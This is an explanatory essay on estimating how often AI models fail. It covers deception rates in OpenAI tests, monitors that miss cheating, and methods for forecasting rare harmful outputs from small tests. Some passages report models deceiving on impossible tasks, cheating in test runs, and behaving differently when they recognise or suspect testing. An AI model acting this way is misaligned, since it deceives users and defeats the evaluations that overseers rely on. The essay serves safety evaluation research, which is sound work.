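Researchers choose the number of trials in a test, so they know the denominator of the failure rate exactly. But users would encounter different rates, because the scenarios in a test don't occur in the same proportions as real tasks.

Suppose a test of cheating has 25 scenarios that count equally. A model that always cheats in one and never in the others will score 4 percent. Its cheating rate in real use could be close to zero or far higher than 4 percent, depending on how often people give it tasks like that one.

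OpenAI's deception figures show how much the setting matters. The last row comes from the reasoning monitor, and the others come from tests in which OpenAI made tasks partly or wholly impossible:

| Setting | o3 | GPT-5-thinking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't remove | 47% | 17% | 2.8 |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 5.5 |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 9.7 |
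| Responses checked by the reasoning monitor | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3 |

GPT-5-thinking scored as more honest in every row, but the size of the difference varied from test to test, and none of the three test rates is a usable estimate of the rate in the last row. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* similarly warns that error rates on the company's mental-health tests don't represent average traffic, because OpenAI built those tests around cases that its models handled badly.

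Failure rates measured in tests can also be too low. AEI reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and was more likely to deceive when it didn't recognise this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) cautioned that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Designed tests have missed failures too. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating in test runs. The institute estimated the share this monitor missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found, and it describes its results as lower bounds. Those examples leave out any cheating that people missed, so the monitor may miss more than the institute estimated.

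The table compares the main counts. "Unclear" means that the published figure doesn't settle the question.

| Count | Denominator | Coverage | Detection efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Unknown | Mostly cases in the news | Unknown |
| OECD monitor | Unknown | News reports online | Unknown |
| METR's agent incidents | Unknown | Documented cases only | Unknown |
| California collision reports | Miles driven | All public-road testing, by law | Probably high, but for collisions and not AI failures |
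| Potts and Sudhof | 100,000 conversations | All of them | Unknown; only agreement between models |
| OpenAI, sycophancy | Live responses, number unclear | Random sample, size unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, deceptive reasoning | Responses, number unclear | Unclear | 84% |
| OpenAI, harassment | Forecast for all outputs | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, mental-health risk | Weekly users | Unclear | Unclear |
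| Anthropic, disempowerment | 1.5 million conversations | All of them | Unclear |
| OpenAI's deception tests | Test responses, number unclear | No live use | Unclear |
| UK AISI's cheating tests | Test runs | No live use | Estimated from cheating that people found |

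## Can the failures that are seen predict kinds and rates never yet seen?

Published counts cover failures that have already happened, but a company releasing an AI system also needs to know about failures too rare to appear in its tests. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would have a 99 percent chance of containing no such prompt, but ten billion user prompts would include about a hundred.

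Rutherford's formula could predict rare events from common ones. In Geiger and Marsden's 1913 experiment with silver foil, the corrected count at 60 degrees was 101 flashes a minute. The formula predicts 7.3 at 150 degrees from that number alone, and they found 6.95. Researchers have tried three ways to predict rare AI failures: extending the trend seen in a small test, making failures artificially common and working back to their normal rate, and calculating their probability from the model's internal workings.

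### Extending the tail of a small test

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that got a harmless answer once may get a harmful one the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt gets a harmful answer its *elicitation probability*, p. This measures how close each prompt comes to causing a failure, even in a test where none occurs.

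Their forecast has four steps, with all logarithms natural:

1. Convert each prompt's p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
2. Estimate S, the share of all prompts that score above ψ. For the i-th highest of M scores, S is about i/(M + 1).
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a.

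The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the tested range. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, gives some reason to expect this. The highest values from many distributions follow one of three standard patterns, and in one of these, the Gumbel pattern, log S is nearly a straight line.

Suppose the company in the running example tests 1,000 prompts chosen at random from its 2,000,000 monthly conversations. The riskiest has a p of 1 in 1,000 and the tenth riskiest has a p of 1 in 10,000, with the others on a line between them. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 therefore changes log₁₀ p from −4 to −3, which multiplies it by 0.75. On a straight line, every further tenfold step multiplies it by 0.75 again:

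| One prompt in | log₁₀ p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% |
| 2,000,000 | −1.16 | 6.9% |

The company should expect the riskiest prompt of the month to cause a failure about 7 percent of the time, although no prompt in the test did so more than 0.1 percent of the time.

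The slope a of this line is −8.0. The next table shows what happens if the slope is slightly different but the line still passes through the highest test score:

| Slope a | Highest p among 2,000,000 prompts | Prompts with a p of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| −5.3 | 19% | 1 in 350,000 |
| −7.2 | 9.0% | 1 in 2.7 million |
| −8.0 | 6.9% | 1 in 6.6 million |
| −8.8 | 5.4% | 1 in 16 million |
| −10.7 | 3.4% | 1 in 120 million |

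Changing the slope by 10 percent moves the highest p by a fifth to a third and the frequency of very risky prompts by a factor of about 2.4. The real uncertainty is larger, because even if the tail is exactly straight, ten scores determine its slope only to within about a third at best. That is the difference between the middle row and the top or bottom one, so the company might get anywhere from six very risky prompts a month to one every five years.

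Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the worst 28 percent were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight line.

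Measuring p is difficult, because finding a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repeating a prompt would take tens of thousands of answers. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but ignores every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they generated 100 to 500 answers per request and searched them for a telltale word. About three times in four, the resulting forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50 percent. In both cases, p covers only the harmful answers that the check recognises, so the forecasts leave out any that it misses.

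### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the same forecast on real users' prompts from the toxic part of WildChat. They scored each prompt by the model's probability of beginning its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and used it to predict the highest probability among another 2,050. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only eight times as large as the first.

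They show mathematically that the forecast error has several parts:

- *Chance* in which prompts end up in the test. With ten scores, this makes the forecast too high on average, because the highest score in a test tends to be rarer than its rank suggests.
- *Curvature.* If the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, the forecast is too low. If they level off, it is too high.
- *A missing kind of prompt.* If some rare, risky kind is absent from the test but present in use, the forecast is too low.

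The last of these can make the forecast wrong by any amount. Suppose that in the worked example, one prompt in 100,000 is of a kind that makes the system fail 90 percent of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99 percent chance of containing none of them. Then the ten highest scores, the fitted line and the forecast of 7 percent would be the same as before, but the month's conversations would include about 20 of these prompts and about 18 failures. Choosing a better curve wouldn't help, because the test results contain no information about the missing kind.

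This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. One model wrote all the requests for each substance by following an instruction, so they were probably more alike than real users' requests.

A team can check for curvature by fitting the line to a small part of its test and predicting the rest. The check also reveals missing kinds of prompt if they are common enough to appear in the full test. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts in much the same way, against sets of up to 90,000 requests. Their deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test, while the worked example goes from 1,000 prompts to 2,000,000, a factor of 2,000.

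Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst behaviour is easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large collection of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the worst behaviour in the deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, the model had to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold on passwords not seen in training. It also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

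A model can become easier to forecast by becoming less safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard, the squared error of the forecast fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. They fixed this by ignoring any part of the training signal that would raise a prompt's risk.

The training also relied on a collection that already contained the optimised attacks. It can make a small test more informative about kinds of attack the developer knows, but Schwarzer and Niekum didn't test it on kinds that were absent from training.

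### Making a rare failure common

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* describes a method for estimating the rates of failures that safety training has made rare. In its main example, the language model Qwen3-8B has to write a line of code that compares two secret tokens. An ordinary equality test may finish sooner if the tokens differ early, which gives an attacker information about the secret, so secure code takes the same time whatever the tokens are. After training on secure code, the model writes the ordinary test so rarely that 2,000 attempts typically produce no failures.

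The first step is to amplify the failure by reversing the effect of the training. At each word, or part of a word, the amplified model uses the probabilities

log p_α = log p_before + α (log p_before − log p_after) − log Z

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities before and after the safety training, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model and 0 gives the original. Higher values push the model further from what the training taught it.

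The second step is to find a value of α at which failures are common but their rate is still rising steadily. ALE chooses it by measuring how far the model's outputs have moved from the original model's, so nobody has to label failures at this stage. In the example, it chose 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 attempts (about 12 percent) failed.

The last step is to estimate the trained model's failure rate by extending a straight line from α = 4.5 back to −1:

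rate at −1 = rate at 4.5 × e^(−5.5 s)

Here s is the slope of the log failure rate. ALE calculates it from the word probabilities of the 124 failures, so it needs no second measurement. This result is also sensitive to the slope. With an illustrative slope of 1.6, a rate of 12 percent becomes 18 failures per million. Making the slope 10 percent steeper lowers the estimate to about 8 per million, and making it 10 percent shallower raises it to 44.

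The researchers compared ALE's estimates with direct counts for 41 combinations of model and task. Some of the counts took hundreds of thousands of attempts. The estimates were within a factor of three of the counted rates for 37 of the combinations, at failure rates as low as a few in 100,000.

The same batch of failures can also give an estimate by *importance sampling*. This method weights each amplified failure by how much less likely the trained model is to write it. It doesn't assume a straight line, but it can only weight failures that appear in the batch. The table shows five of the twelve harder combinations of model and task, in which the model had to write whole functions and could fail in several ways:

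| Failures per million, counted directly | Share of real failures whose code also appeared in the amplified batch | Straight-line estimate ÷ direct count | Importance-sampling estimate ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 80 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 3,900 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 90 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |

In the first row, the amplified model failed in different ways from the real one, and the importance sampling estimate was barely one percent of the true rate. Its 95 percent interval ran from 0.8 to 2 percent of the true rate, so the estimate looked precise. The researchers had calculated the interval by resampling the batch, which can't produce kinds of failure missing from the batch. In the second row, one failure with a very large weight made the estimate eleven times too high.

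When the amplified failures closely resemble the real ones, importance sampling is usually the better method. On short expressions that could fail in only one way, it had a typical error of 19 percent when extra labelled attempts were used to set the level of amplification, compared with 36 percent for the straight line. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses importance sampling, to estimate the probability that a given query produces a harmful answer.

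An evaluator can't know the share in the second column without counting the real failures, which the method is meant to avoid. A large gap between the two estimates is a warning sign, but a small gap doesn't guarantee that they are accurate, because both can be too low, as in the third row.

ALE also needs the word probabilities of both models, and someone must already have trained the model against the failure being measured. It estimates how rare a known failure has become on a chosen set of prompts. The evidence so far comes from one model and short pieces of code.

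### How to score an estimate of something rare

Choosing between such methods requires a way to score their errors. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a test case in which methods estimate how often a small language model's top choice is a particular word, given random inputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use the same models and focus on words with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Those probabilities come from running the models about four billion times for each kind of input.

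The ordinary difference between an estimate and the truth is a poor score, because an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million event would look almost perfect. Comparing logarithms avoids this but makes the error infinite if the estimate is zero, as it often is for methods that search for inputs and find none. Parulekar and Liu score an estimate p of a true probability q with

penalty = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

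The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The exponent α, which has nothing to do with ALE's α, sets how much worse it is to estimate too low than too high. With ε at zero, and scaled so that it depends only on the ratio of p to q, the penalty is:

| Estimate | Penalty, α = 1.5 | Penalty, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
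| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |

The case for the right-hand column is that overestimates and underestimates have different consequences. If the estimate is too high, the company wastes effort on checks or delays a release, but if it is too low, the company may release a system that harms people, and nobody will be looking for the failures.

The choice of penalty can change which method scores best. Parulekar and Liu's method reaches a rare event in stages, each fairly likely given the one before. For instance, if one case in ten passes each of nine stages, the event has a probability of one in a billion. With the equal penalty, this method beat the best earlier one on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. The earlier method, which tends to estimate too high, did better when the penalty was larger for low estimates.

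Schwarzer and Niekum penalise overestimates and underestimates equally when they train a model. This is reasonable because an overestimate isn't a reliable safety margin when the size of the error changes from case to case. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, for example, the earlier method overestimated most for the rarest events. A company would do better to report the most accurate estimate it can and add a stated margin. It still makes sense for the company to penalise underestimates more heavily when choosing which method to trust.

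### Estimating the risk from inside the model

Companies often look for rare failures by having people or programs search for inputs that cause them, then training the model on what they find. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that such a search can't show that the remaining risk is low. There are too many possible inputs to try, and users may search harder than the testers did. A capable system might also behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested. A search that finds no failures sets no limit on the failure rate unless somebody knows how many failures it would miss.

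The center, known as ARC, proposes to calculate the probability of failure from the model's internal numbers, its *activations*. Its simplest method starts with a description of the inputs and calculates the average activations in the first layer and how they vary together. It uses these to calculate the same quantities for the second layer, and so on to the output. It then calculates the probability that the output crosses the threshold for failure, without finding an input that makes it do so.

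ARC gives an example in which a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active for one input in 100 and they are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if the features came in ten independent pairs, with both features in a pair always active together, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰. Estimating it therefore requires knowing how the features are related.

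When ARC published this argument, its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling. According to the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, the methods that use internal information beat plain sampling on small language models, and ARC then moved to a simpler problem, networks with random weights.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple networks 256 units wide. Their method tracks the averages of activations, how pairs of them vary together, and relationships among larger groups. Using about as much compute as running 5,695 sampled inputs, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30 percent. Plain sampling with that many inputs does worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than about 1 in 5,700.

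These networks had four layers and were untrained. On a related task, the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling once the network had eight hidden layers. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and says the method would need changes to work on trained networks. Training creates relationships between activations that random networks don't have, and the method would have to identify which of them matter.

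Even tiny trained networks are hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as difficult test cases, while large language models have many billions. In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd started a contest to improve the estimates for random networks, and on the contest page they call the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard". ARC's approach also needs a program that recognises a catastrophic output, and ARC doesn't yet know how to build a good one.

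Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the project has about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of trained networks very likely exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding them is practical.

### A mechanism and a curve

Christiano also contrasts neural networks with physics, where researchers usually manage to explain a surprising result well enough that calculation agrees with experiment. Nobody can calculate from a language model's internals how often it will solve a simple type of maths problem, so the only way to find out is to run the model and count its correct answers.

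Rutherford derived his formula from an explanation of what happens to a single particle near a single nucleus, and Geiger and Marsden tested it term by term over counts that varied by a factor of 250,000. The straight line through ten test scores doesn't describe any process inside the model. Its slope and intercept are fitted to the same scores it summarises, and must be refitted for every new model or type of failure.

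ALE is in between. It intervenes on the model by reversing a known change from safety training. But nothing guarantees that the log failure rate will follow a straight line, and the researchers report the straight line as an observation.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* states a rule that would exclude both: never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. A method that followed this rule could in principle predict a new kind of failure. But according to the same essay, ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use a trained network's structure in this way.

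Rutherford's formula also fails when a new mechanism appears. It assumes that electric repulsion is the only force on the alpha particle. If a particle is fast enough to come very close to a nucleus, the strong nuclear force acts on it too, and the counts no longer match the formula. But the formula also gives the distance of closest approach for any speed and angle, so physicists knew which collisions to check for a mismatch. A line fitted to ten test scores doesn't show evaluators where to check, because it looks the same whether a new kind of failure starts at one prompt in 10,000 or doesn't exist.
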